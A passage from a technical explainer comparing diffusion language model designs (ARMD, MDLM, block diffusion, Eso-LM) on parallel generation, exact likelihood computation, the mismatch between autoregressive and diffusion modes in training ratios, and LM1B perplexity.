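ARMD can also generate in parallel by dividing a text into up to four equal streams. It writes the first token of each stream one at a time, then adds one token to every stream at each step, so tokens written in the same step are far apart in the text. With a model fine-tuned on this pattern, generating four tokens per step instead of one cut the time per text from 3.51 to 0.93 seconds and raised generative perplexity only from 36.5 to 39.4.

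Because this pattern is fixed in advance, the likelihood requires no sum over orders. ARMD could compute the exact likelihood under its parallel sampler in one pass, with the attention mask hiding tokens written in the same step from each other. Karami and Ghodsi do not report perplexity for the parallel sampler, but doing so would directly measure how much generating four tokens at a time worsens it.

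### Models with an autoregressive mode

Some diffusion models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, can also generate text from left to right, one token at a time. In this autoregressive mode, they can compute an exact likelihood in one pass, but that likelihood describes only how the model generates text in that mode.

The two modes can differ even after perfect training. In the toy dataset from the opening section, a perfect autoregressive mode would produce QS 10% of the time, but a diffusion mode that reveals both letters at once would produce it 14% of the time. Real models also have training errors, which may affect the two modes differently.

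The difference matters little for ranking existing texts, such as candidate answers, documents for a training set or prompts in a perplexity filter. These tasks need a consistent score from a competent model, and GPT-2 often provides one for text it didn't write. Membership tests designed for autoregressive models could also use this mode, but they might miss memorisation that appears only when the model sees context on both sides.

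The autoregressive likelihood is not a valid substitute in a training ratio when the diffusion mode generated the answers. In the earlier example of an update that changes only the probability of B given A, the left-to-right likelihood of "AB" rises by 13%, but a sampler that reveals both tokens at once produces "AB" exactly as often as before. Clipping the left-to-right ratio would limit a change that has no effect on the sampler. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline in the policy gradient is also no longer harmless, because ∇ log p averages to zero over answers drawn from p, but not generally over answers drawn from a different distribution.

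A developer could avoid the mismatch by generating the training answers in autoregressive mode. Generation would be slower, and any benefit to the diffusion mode would depend on how well the improvement carries over through the shared weights. Another option is speculative decoding, in which the diffusion mode drafts several tokens and the autoregressive mode accepts or rejects them. With the standard acceptance rule, the diffusion mode affects only the speed, and the output follows the autoregressive distribution exactly, so the autoregressive likelihood is the correct one for the output.

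For the same reason, perplexity in the autoregressive mode can't measure how much the text worsens when the diffusion mode reveals more tokens per step.

### Choosing between the designs

The perplexities below are the best available LM1B figures from the two papers. The number of passes follows from each architecture, assuming one pass can score the same step in every block.

| Design | Parallel generation | Unmasking order | Passes to score one order of L tokens | LM1B perplexity |
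|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | no | left to right | 1 | 21.86, exact |
| MDLM | whole text | free | L | at most 26.82 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 4 | within a block | free within a block | 4 | at most 28.23 |
| Eso-LM, all diffusion | whole text | free | 1 | at most 31.65 |
| Eso-LM, one eighth diffusion | about an eighth of tokens | free, then left to right | 1 | at most 23.02 |
| ARMD | up to 4 tokens in tests | mostly left to right in training | 1 | 22.36, type not stated |

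None of these designs combines parallel generation over the whole text, a free order, autoregressive-level perplexity and an exact likelihood. Giving up the free order helps most in computing the likelihood, because a fixed order removes the sum over orders even if the sampler reveals several tokens at once. Eso-LM could also use a fixed parallel order, but whether that would produce text as good as a flexible order does is untested here.

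The upper bounds can't establish an exact ranking, especially as the block diffusion figure is an ordinary ELBO and the MDLM figure uses 1,000 orders. The evidence that causal attention worsens perplexity is firmer, because the ablation changed the attention pattern and kept the rest of the method much the same. Its models were about the size of GPT-2 small. Sahoo and colleagues cite later work that scaled Eso-LM to 1.7 billion parameters and found its accuracy competitive with MDLM's on benchmarks scored by likelihood, so the loss in perplexity may matter less in larger models.
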